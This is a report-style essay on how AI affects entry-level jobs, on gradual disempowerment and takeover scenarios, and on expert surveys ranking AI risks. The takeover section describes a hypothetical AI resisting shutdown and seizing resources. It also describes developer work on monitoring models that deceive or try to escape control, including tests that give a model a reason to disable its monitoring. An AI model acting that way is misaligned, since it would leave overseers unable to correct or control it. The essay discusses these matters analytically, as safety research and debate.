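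Rising interest rates explain the start of the decline better than its continuation. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that interest rates affect employment generally but do not explain the fall in entry-level hiring well. The gap in their payroll data also kept widening long after rates had peaked. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment. Most of the decline therefore remains unexplained, but this does not prove that AI caused the rest.

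Over-hiring during the pandemic is a further complication. Many firms expanded quickly, and a firm that hired people in 2021 whom it would otherwise have needed in 2024 had less reason to recruit that year. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend would imply. The researchers accept that interest rates and the end of the hiring boom may have contributed to the shortfall. The estimate also assumes that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old pace.

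Young people have also struggled in work that AI does not do. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* notes a strong slowdown in teenagers' summer jobs, such as lifeguarding, so something other than AI must have weakened at least part of the youth labour market.

Employers' own explanations for layoffs are unreliable. In October 2025, American employers announced more than 150,000 layoffs and attributed about 31,000 of them to AI, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced job cuts. MIT FutureTech's *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) cautions that it is too soon to tell how much AI is to blame, even when companies publicly name it as the cause. A company that has lost customers or hired too many people may prefer to blame AI, because investors will see the cuts as a sign of modernisation. Fairlie and Wu quote the venture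 capitalist Marc Andreessen, who says AI could not do any of these jobs until December 2025, but he invests in AI and so has a reason to blame something else. Layoff announcements also miss some of AI's effect, because a firm that quietly stops recruiting has no layoffs to announce.

Workers may not know whether AI is the reason they are out of work either. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers. About 3% of them, fewer than 40 people, said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6% said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI. The survey could not count people whom employers would have hired if not for AI, because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were turned down.

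### A comparison that would isolate AI's effect

An ideal experiment would give AI to randomly chosen employers and withhold it from others. Random choice matters because firms that adopt AI early may already be growing faster, or cutting costs more aggressively, than the rest.

Comparing individual firms that use AI with those that don't could give a misleading picture of its effect on total employment. Suppose two call centres each employ 100 people, and only one receives AI. It wins clients from its rival and grows to 110 workers, while the rival shrinks to 80. Comparing the two would suggest that AI added 30 jobs, but total employment has fallen by 10. To measure the overall effect, researchers would have to randomise access to AI across whole cities or markets, track work that moved abroad, and count hires as well as layoffs.

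Between 1920 and 1940, the American company AT&T replaced telephone operators with mechanical switches in city after city. Because the dates differed, James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross could compare young women in cities that had made the change with those in cities that had not. AI companies release a new model almost everywhere on the same day, so there is no comparable set of cities without it.

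*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) compares listed American companies by their exposure to AI agents, using 34.8 million job advertisements. It estimates each firm's exposure from how closely its share price moved with weekly use of agents. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, a more capable coding agent, firms with exposure one standard deviation higher had 4.73% lower growth in job advertisements over six months. The decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs. The study found no such relation for overall AI use after accounting for agents.

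This suggests that agents matter more than chatbots, but share prices reflect many things besides a firm's use of AI. Shares that move with agent use may also move with investors' general mood about technology. Job advertisements are also an imperfect measure of hiring, because some employers advertise posts they have little intention of filling.

### How long the damage lasts

Losing an established job can reduce a person's earnings for years. In a 1993 study, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who had left struggling firms. About five years later, these workers still earned roughly 25% less than they otherwise would have, partly because skills and seniority built up at one firm are worth less at another.

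People who miss a first job seem to recover better, provided the job shortage ends. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadian graduates who entered the labour market in a typical recession initially earned about 9% less, and that the gap closed within about ten years. Employers resume hiring for the same jobs after a recession, but they have no reason to do so if software has permanently taken over the work.

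Call-centre workers' job moves suggest where people go when their occupation shrinks. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, 10.8% of those who moved on went into technical support, customer success, software or data jobs, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These figures include people who left by choice, so they do not measure the effect of losing a job to AI.

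Many displaced workers can remain worse off even after an economy recovers from a wave of automation. Feigenbaum and Gross found that automation eliminated most telephone operators' jobs, yet the young women who came after them were just as likely to be employed, because clerical and service work grew. But ten years later, the operators themselves were more likely than comparable women to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

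How far this precedent applies to AI is uncertain. A mechanical switch could connect calls but not type letters or keep accounts, so clerical work was available to the next generation. A system that can do most office tasks would close off many of those alternatives at once. It might also do the new tasks it creates, such as checking other systems' answers, and so weaken one of the two forces that supported employment in the past.

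So far, young Americans' employment in occupations less exposed to AI has grown enough to offset most of the fall in more exposed ones. Total employment among 22- to 25-year-olds is only about 2% lower than in November 2022. Some of the jobs in less exposed occupations may pay less or offer worse prospects, which employment totals do not measure.

A shortage of entry-level jobs could also cause harm later. Juniors learn by doing the simple tasks that AI now does, and a firm that recruits few of them today will have fewer experienced staff to promote in ten years. The Straits Times recommends paid apprenticeships for this reason. Individual employers have little incentive to offer them, since rivals can hire the apprentices once they are trained.

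Governments can do more about lost income than about lost experience. Irwin and Brown describe an essay by Gene Sperling, a former adviser to three American presidents, who would use revenue from AI-driven productivity to create jobs in care, education and public services. He puts full employment ahead of cash payments. His plan depends on there still being work that people do better than AI or that others prefer people to do. If little such work remained, cash could replace wages, but not the influence people have because employers and governments need their labour.

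## Scenarios in which AI replaces humans across society

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that if AI did most paid work, people could gradually lose most of their influence over the economy, the state and culture, even if no AI system malfunctioned or seized power. Discussions of AI replacing humanity often confuse this scenario with a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system or a deliberate handover to AI as humanity's successor. None of these three scenarios has happened.

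### Sudden takeover and deliberate handover

A superintelligent system would outperform people at almost every mental task. In a sudden takeover, such a system pursues a goal that conflicts with human interests, and people cannot stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to switch it off and would acquire factories and power stations, because both would lead to more paperclips. Nobody would have to program it to seek power, since survival and resources help with almost any goal.

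In a deliberate handover, people would choose to let AI replace them. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants developers to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide the future of life, according to a WIRED report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. In a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Richard Sutton, who won computing's highest award in 2025, compares AI systems to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

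The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says that few people hold such views, but that those who do hold very influential positions. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* cites Google's co-founder Larry Page, who reportedly argued in 2015 that digital life was a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, opposed the idea at an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors, arguing that AI should remain a tool, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

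Some writers would accept an AI successor to humanity only on certain conditions. *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers whether AI systems would be conscious, whether they would be distinct individuals, and whether they would care about art and philosophy. An AI built to maximise paperclips would study physics to build better machines, but it might have no use for music. Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in AI, so nobody could currently confirm that a successor was conscious. In the gradual scenario, people might never ask whether AI met these conditions, because nobody would ever decide to hand over the future.

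### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues assume that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People influence these systems openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also by being necessary to them. An employer who needs workers has a reason to keep them healthy and trained, and a government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers cannot ignore them all. Cultures depend on people too, because a movement that ruins its followers' lives tends to die out. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has been present in every society so far.

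The next premise is that AI could take over the work people are now needed for, including the new tasks that automation creates. Employers would then have less reason to pay people. As wages fell, people would have less power as customers, and companies would produce more of what other buyers wanted.

The state could become less dependent on its citizens in the same way. If most tax revenue came from companies that run AI, a government could neglect voters' education and health without losing much revenue. If AI also did the work of police officers and soldiers, a ruler would no longer depend on people who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

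*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this with countries that live on oil revenue, and argues that governments should tax AI use while they still have a reason to look after their people. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on public jobs and services. Those two countries better illustrate how citizens can live comfortably with little political say. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state's source of income does not determine how it treats people.

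In culture, AI could produce most of the articles, songs and videos that people consume, and provide much of their companionship. Ideas would then no longer have to keep people productive to spread. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could serve existing bad incentives more effectively. For instance, a company that already profits from a compulsive game could use AI to make the game harder to stop playing.

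The argument also relies on losses in one area causing losses in another. Suppose companies that run AI pay most of a country's taxes and ask for lighter rules on human oversight. Ministers would have a reason to agree, and the new rules would let the companies hand more decisions to AI. Voters who get their news and advice from AI might see this as common sense. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario set around 2049 in which elections still take place, but representatives merely ratify recommendations from AI systems.

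Competition would put anyone who didn't adopt AI at a disadvantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies replacing human managers with AI, even though no one wants to surrender authority, because any company that kept its human managers would immediately fall behind.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens to them. They distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence falls but they may live well, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose, for illustration, that a country's yearly income is 100 units, of which 60 are wages. AI raises the total to 300 but cuts wages to 30, and the state pays workers another 60 from taxes on capital. Workers now receive 90, so they are 50% richer, but their share of national income has fallen from 60%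 to 30%, and two thirds of their income now depends on state payments. If AI-run businesses then bid up the price of land and energy, or if the state cut the payments, relative disempowerment could become absolute.

*Gradual Disempowerment* calls the outcome an existential catastrophe, a term usually reserved for human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's potential. The term is easiest to justify if people can no longer feed themselves. If people remain prosperous but have no influence, whether the term fits depends on how much one values self-government.

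### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A risk is decisive if existential catastrophe would come from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares accumulative risk with climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

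A decisive catastrophe begins with one superintelligent system, spreads through almost every part of society and accelerates at once, whereas an accumulative catastrophe begins with many AI systems that each affect particular institutions, and the damage combines over time.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has eroded trust in government. A cyberattack then cuts electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer believe official information riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The cyberattack might look like the cause, but a society without the earlier damage could have survived it.

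Kasirzadeh's general list of AI's social risks includes energy use and job displacement, but energy use plays no part in her 2040 scenario. The scenario also differs from gradual disempowerment, which needs no trigger and might never lead to a visible collapse. Backup power stations would help prevent the catastrophe she describes but would do little to preserve people's political influence.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Most economies recovered, however, so the pandemic is evidence that a shock can spread quickly but not that the damage would be permanent.

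### Ownership, votes and aligned AI

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, the researcher Tom Davidson raises several objections, including that people who stopped earning wages could still own companies, land and shares. AI systems could invest people's money for them, and if AI systems somehow earned an income, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people. Davidson also argues that people with money would keep their influence over culture, because AI would have to produce what they wanted to pay for.

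Defenders of the gradual scenario reply that shares have value only if a state enforces their owners' rights. Someone who loses their savings today can still work, but someone who lives entirely on investments or public payments has nothing to fall back on. These defenders also question whether consumers would keep control of culture, since culture shapes what consumers want.

Ownership is also very unequal. Davidson accepts that most people could lose power to a small group of capital owners, executives and officials, even if nobody in that group set out to seize it. He mainly disputes the claim that the group would lose power too. This difference matters a great deal for policy, even if it might matter little to a bookkeeper without savings. Redistribution and competition law could address a concentration of power among people, but might not be enough if nobody controlled the AI systems.

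Davidson also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if the AI was well aligned (reliably served their interests), because people are often selfish and incompetent. A truthful AI adviser could, for example, warn each voter about a harmful law. Whether this would work depends on whom the AI serves. A tax office's system might faithfully follow the office's rules even if ministers and citizens had little say in them. Defenders compare this with Britain's tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name although he no longer decides how to spend it. But English kings noticed that they were losing power, and Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament before it had him executed, so the comparison also suggests that those who are losing power may resist.

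Much of the dispute depends on what "aligned" means. Every system in the gradual scenario could be aligned if the word means doing what the developer wants and approves of, but the scenario requires misalignment by definition if it means serving humanity's considered interests. Davidson thinks the scenario is most distinctive in an intermediate case, where AI does not seek power but persistently fails to serve people well. He doubts that this would last, because people could have millions of AI systems work on improving alignment. He guesses that everybody losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

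He also makes the best case he can for the opposite view. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival groups of countries compete. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and gives them an advantage over other people, so companies that sell more truthful systems lose business. People adopt beliefs that justify their choices, including the belief that AI deserves to succeed humanity. People's share of resources keeps shrinking even if no AI system seeks power, mostly because politics and markets fail.

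The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such accounts leave out resistance. He says that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes the process worse but none that slows it, so in their accounts society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money, and fear of AI could likewise produce mass movements, new laws or violent conflict before AI is capable enough to replace anyone.

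This is a serious gap, since workers and voters have often changed how a technology spread. But some forms of resistance depend on influence that people lose in this scenario. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so workers would have the most leverage while AI still did only part of their jobs. Jedlička claims only that the future could unfold in many ways besides a steady decline, and does not predict that resistance would succeed.

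### Attempts to model and measure the process

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as the share of income that goes to people rather than AI, the share of popular culture that AI produces, and the complexity of laws. These measures would need careful interpretation, since a minister may lose influence by signing whatever an AI system drafts but not by using one to translate a treaty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment in military AI. It warns that people might not detect small losses of control until they had given up authority.

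*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a state in which people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. A country could therefore rely on AI for every tax assessment without meeting the definition, provided that it kept enough trained officials to take the work back. The paper places human agency on a scale from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence) and treats the chance of permanent loss separately. Scoring a real society would still require a judgement about which forms of influence matter and whose.

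A mathematical model in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) deals with one person who relies on an AI adviser. In simplified form, it measures

disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone − what they can expect to achieve with the adviser

where both terms use the person's original goals. If somebody could have achieved 10 units alone and can expect 7 with the adviser, the index is 3. If the advice is good enough to raise the result to 12, the index is −2. In the model, growing influence by the adviser worsens the results that the person could secure by ignoring its messages. The model leaves out advisers that change what a person wants, which is the main concern in the cultural part of the gradual scenario.

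The largest body of data comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to disempower users. A conversation had this potential if it could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. In one pattern, users asked Claude to write romantic messages word for word, over 50 to more than 100 exchanges. Some users who sent messages written by Claude later regretted it.

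Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs was the most common severe form, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Among user-rated conversations, moderate or severe potential seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why, and the mix of people who left ratings may have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so training models on such ratings could encourage the behaviour.

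Two of the paper's four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They suggest that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, and that if the AI distorted its partners' judgement, more of the economy and culture would drift away from human values. Their data cannot show whether this is happening. By their definition, a translator who loses her profession to AI, understands why and goes on living by her values is not disempowered. The low rate of severe cases is therefore only weak evidence against the gradual scenario, and the apparent rise is only weak evidence for it.

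### How the scenario fits into risk processes

Suppose a welfare office employs 1,000 caseworkers. AI begins to draft their decisions, and errors fall from 6% to 3%. The office then keeps 200 people to check a sample of cases, and ten years later it has 20, none of whom has ever decided a case without AI. Every annual review has reported faster decisions, fewer errors and lower costs. A new government that wanted to change who receives support would have to rely on the system's supplier to make the change and confirm that it worked.

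This change would produce no failure to score in a failure mode and effects analysis and no event to record in an incident database. An assessor could still have listed "loss of the ability to decide cases without AI" in a risk register in the first year. But the benefits were immediate and measurable, while the loss would matter only if the office later needed that ability. A single office could hire and train new caseworkers, but if every office had made the same change, few experienced people would be left to train them.

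Responsibility would also be hard to assign. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models gradual loss of control in three stages, from a hazard (AI with general capabilities) to an event (AI displaces human labour) to a consequence (people lose autonomy). The hazard is the product itself, so a developer could remove it only by not building the product. The paper concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs. No single employer or ministry could do much there, because each would be responsible for only a tiny part.

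Davidson argues that the slow pace is a reason to wait, because people will understand the problem better once it starts and can use AI to help solve it. Waiting is reasonable as long as people can still reverse course. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, markets and infrastructure could become so dependent on AI that removing it would risk their collapse, while people would lose the skills needed to take over. *Policy myopia* adds that visible crises could absorb governments' attention while the slower loss continued.

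Kasirzadeh recommends different institutions for the two kinds of existential risk. For decisive risks, she proposes central controls on advanced AI, like those on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their data, as financial regulators do when they watch for threats to the whole banking system. Such a body could require the welfare office to keep enough caseworkers who can decide cases unaided. It would have to set that minimum before the office fell below it, based on an argument rather than recorded harm.

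### The place of sudden takeover in technical safety work

Sudden takeover is also speculative, but AI companies spend money to prevent it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match skilled people across a wide range of mental tasks. They argue that developers must prepare for severe harms before there is clear evidence of the abilities that could cause them, because "we cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild".

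Their plan covers misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. This includes deception and attempts to escape human control. The developer first tries to train a model that does not pursue harmful goals. The developer also monitors the model and restricts its access to other systems in case the training fails, as a company might do with an employee it did not trust.

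Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks. They use the term much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe do, for harms that arise between several people, organisations or AI systems and that correcting any one of them would not have prevented. Gradual disempowerment fits this definition closely. Shah and colleagues call structural risks "a much bigger category" and explain that developers are poorly placed to address them, since doing so often requires new norms or institutions. Because the exclusion is based on what a developer can do, it is not evidence about how likely or severe the harm is.

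Developers can also study parts of a takeover on a small scale. They can put a model in a simulated office, give it a reason to disable its monitoring and see what it does. A trial in one welfare office would reveal much less about a society in which every institution had stopped needing people. Another reason to work on takeover now is that an AI system that sought power would resist correction, and people might notice too late.

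Technical work covers only part of the takeover scenario. Shah and colleagues concentrate on systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults at non-physical tasks, and leave new risks from superintelligence to later research. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) included misaligned AI under "dangerous capabilities", which surveyed experts rated the most severe risk over the next five years.

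Some of the technical work could also help with the gradual scenario. Shah and colleagues point out that methods for training models towards any chosen target would let regulators specify a target. A government could, for example, require the welfare office's system to explain each decision in terms a caseworker could check, though the office would still need caseworkers with the time and training to do so.

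## How experts and the public rank these harms when asked

Experts on AI risk rank environmental harm and job loss differently depending on the question. When Saeri and colleagues asked how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030 despite sensible precautions, both harms ranked in the top five. Neither ranked in the top five when they asked which three risks worried people most.

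### How the Delphi study worked

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds, so they can change their minds without deferring to whoever is most senior. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. The study covered the 24 risk subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository.

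Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Someone who expected serious but limited damage might put 60 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic".

They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments take no new precautions specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short, and accept that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

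The scale covered ten kinds of harm. These are its top three levels for three of them:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Major long-term effects, up to severe damage to an ecosystem |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Widespread ecosystem collapse, up to irreversible loss of habitat |
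| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion | Devastation of a continent, up to global ecological collapse |

Other columns described intangible harms, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, says experts were supposed to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds of harm. Environmental harm could therefore count as catastrophic because of its cost, even if it did not devastate a continent.

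### The estimates with and without mitigation

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm at 12% and inequality and unemployment at 11%. The table shows these five alongside three risks that fell below 10%.

| Risk | Experts claiming knowledge of it | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
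|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 17% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | Above 11% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
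| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 7% |

The 17% figure for environmental harm comes from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. The figure may be unreliable, because the same article wrongly names fraud as the experts' most common top concern.

Saeri and colleagues also calculated an average severity for each risk, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic. Neither environmental harm nor inequality and unemployment made the top five under business as usual. False information ranked fifth, at 3.44, although it was given a lower chance of catastrophe than environmental harm was. The people who rated environmental harm must therefore have put more of their remaining points on the lower severity levels. They may have disagreed with one another, or each may have been very unsure.

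### Why the two harms stay above 10%

Mitigation lowered the estimate for environmental harm by about 5 percentage points and the estimate for competitive dynamics by about 10. Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons why some estimates fell further than others: experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or the estimates may have started higher. The last reason cannot explain this difference, because both estimates started at about 17%.

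The experts' comments suggest that politics affected their answers. One wrote that there were "very easy things industry can do to cool race dynamics", such as setting minimum standards together. Another thought that nobody was likely to tackle environmental harm in the current political situation. Cleaner electricity and smaller models are already available, so this is a judgement about what governments and companies will do. An expert argued that inequality was deeply entrenched in economic and social systems, which a safety measure inside a model would not change.

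Chance could also account for some of the difference. Only 34 people rated environmental harm, the fewest for any risk and half as many as rated competitive dynamics. If their answers varied as much as those on competitive dynamics, the 95% interval around 17% would run from roughly 10% to 24%. With so few raters, the gap between 12% and the 10% line means little. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference level for comparison and note that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it.

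The 12% figures for environmental harm and for weapons also come from largely different groups of people. Someone who studies data-centre emissions may worry about them more than a weapons specialist would, but could just as easily worry less. The study therefore compares each group's view of its own subject rather than showing how one group would rank all 24.

### What counts as a $100 billion loss

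The financial threshold is easier to reach for job losses than for many other harms. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion in total, even in a future that went well for most people. The Apollo paper on American wages put the loss in occupations exposed to AI at $28 billion a year, which would total $140 billion over five years. That estimate is disputed, and employers or customers may have gained much of the money.

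If every expert had added up losses in this way, the estimate for inequality and unemployment would probably have been much higher than 11%. Many may instead have followed the scale's wording, which describes a catastrophic financial loss as "economic collapse". A collapse would be far more severe than the scale's figure of $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output.

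The scale also skips losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after a trial run, partly because some risks already cost more than that each year. One expert asked where to put a loss in the gap. The Apollo estimate for a single year would fall there.

Environmental harm is also close to the threshold, depending on what one counts. AI-focused data centres emit very roughly 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and in 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that each tonne does about $190 of damage. Five years of emissions at the current rate would do $57 billion of damage, or $114 billion if emissions averaged twice that rate as the industry grew. But most of that damage would come after 2030, and the question covered only harm by 2030.

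Some experts may not have separated AI's contribution to environmental harm from that of other causes. One called the environmental risk "already severe without AI" and thought AI added a significant portion. Another was concerned about natural disasters upsetting insurers' models, an effect of climate change in general. A third expected only minor or moderate harm where companies managed energy well. An average of such answers combines estimates of different things.

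### How far to trust the probabilities

The experts were specialists in AI risk, and few had a record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject specialists gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than proven forecasters did. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. These biases could raise all 24 figures without changing their order much, but the order would change if the biases were stronger in some fields than in others.

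The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* adds that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Saeri and colleagues cite examples from American dam safety. Engineers can inspect a dam and compare it with thousands of others, but nobody has a similar record for AI. The comparison with dam safety is a fair reason to take the experts' beliefs seriously, but it does not make those beliefs as reliable as an engineer's estimate.

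Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, describes the risks as ones that experts think deserve attention now. "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen," he says in Burnham, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*.

### The experts' top three concerns

In a separate question, every expert saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most over the same five years. Experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Neither environmental harm nor inequality and unemployment was in the top five.

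This question is a better test of how the whole group sets priorities, because everyone chose from the same list. If people had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. The top risk received only about twice that share, so the experts did not agree on what mattered most.

The question does not distinguish people who consider job loss the fourth most serious risk from people who consider it trivial, because neither group adds to the total for job loss. A group with more energy researchers and labour economists might also have chosen differently. Only one expert in eight claimed relevant knowledge of environmental harm, while 60% claimed it for the lack of transparency in AI systems.

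Some of those who chose slow harms were thinking well beyond 2030. One chose the loss of human agency, which overlaps with human replacement, because the best chance of preventing the worst outcomes might come within five years, even if the outcomes came later. Another feared the "slow burn effect of mass labor displacement", followed by falling tax receipts, government deficits and civil unrest. Both concerns are hard to capture in an estimate of harm done by a fixed date.

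### Who is exposed and who is responsible

The experts also used five-point scales to rate seven groups, from AI developers to the general public, on their vulnerability to each risk and their responsibility for dealing with it. AI users and people affected by AI's decisions or outputs had median vulnerability scores of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. The highest responsibility scores went to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, while affected people scored only 2 or 3.

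The hypothetical data centre's neighbours are among the affected people who, as one expert put it, "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

Saeri and colleagues point out that this gap between vulnerability and responsibility is normal. In aviation, passengers are the most vulnerable to a crash, while engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing it. Compulsory standards and the threat of lawsuits give those responsible a reason to act. For AI, such arrangements are new or missing. But the gap is little help in comparing indirect harms with direct ones, because it appears for nearly all 24 risks, including loss of privacy.

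Experts disagreed more about who should answer for job losses. One argued that makers of solar panels owe coal miners nothing, and that call-centre operators who adopt chatbots should look after the workers they displace. Another put much of the responsibility on cloud providers, for favouring large existing customers over start-ups when they allocate computing. Saeri and colleagues think disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, so more data would not settle them. Their scale also combined who ought to act, who is able to act and whose actions cause the harm, and these can be different parties.

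Companies that supply computing and data had a median vulnerability of only 2 for most risks, but environmental harm was one of four exceptions. One expert explained that disputes over land and resources already make data centres difficult to build, so when a data centre harms its neighbours, their opposition can harm the company too.

### Surveys of AI researchers and the public

The results of surveys with other respondents also depend heavily on what the questionnaire includes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a late 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences how much concern various scenarios deserved. About 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening economic inequality. The list had no environmental scenario, so the survey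 cannot show where these researchers would have ranked one.

The public has worried about jobs for several years. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions* describes an older survey that asked Americans how AI would affect different areas of life by 2040. About 55% expected its effect on employment opportunities to be more negative than positive. Only privacy worried more people, at 66%, and it was also the leading concern in a separate, non-scientific survey of experts. Privacy covers direct harms such as data leaks, but also lawful surveillance, so these results don't clearly separate concern about direct harm from concern about indirect harm.

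In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 71% of American adults were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently, 61% about the electricity it needs, and 77% about political chaos. Respondents could be concerned about everything at once, so these percentages measure how widespread each worry is, not which one people want the government to deal with first.

People's worry about a harm also doesn't always match its size. In a September 2025 AP-NORC poll, about four in ten American adults were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, and fewer said the same of meat production. Livestock cause roughly 12% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, while all data centres together cause well under 1%. Some respondents may have been thinking of how fast AI is growing, or of a data centre near their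 home, for which the global share is irrelevant.

### News coverage

The public is more concerned about electricity than one would expect from AI news coverage. Environmental risk made up only about 1.2% of the mentions of AI risk in Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos's analysis of that coverage.

Several things could explain the mismatch. Journalists tend to report events rather than gradual harms. An article about a new power line might discuss bills and planning permission without presenting either as a risk of AI. The analysis appeared in 2025, so it could not include the campaigns before the American elections of November 2026.

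A count of mentions measures how often a subject comes up, but one long investigation of a polluted river may influence readers more than fifty passing references to deepfakes. The count still matters for risk assessment because incident databases draw on the news.

### Votes on data centres

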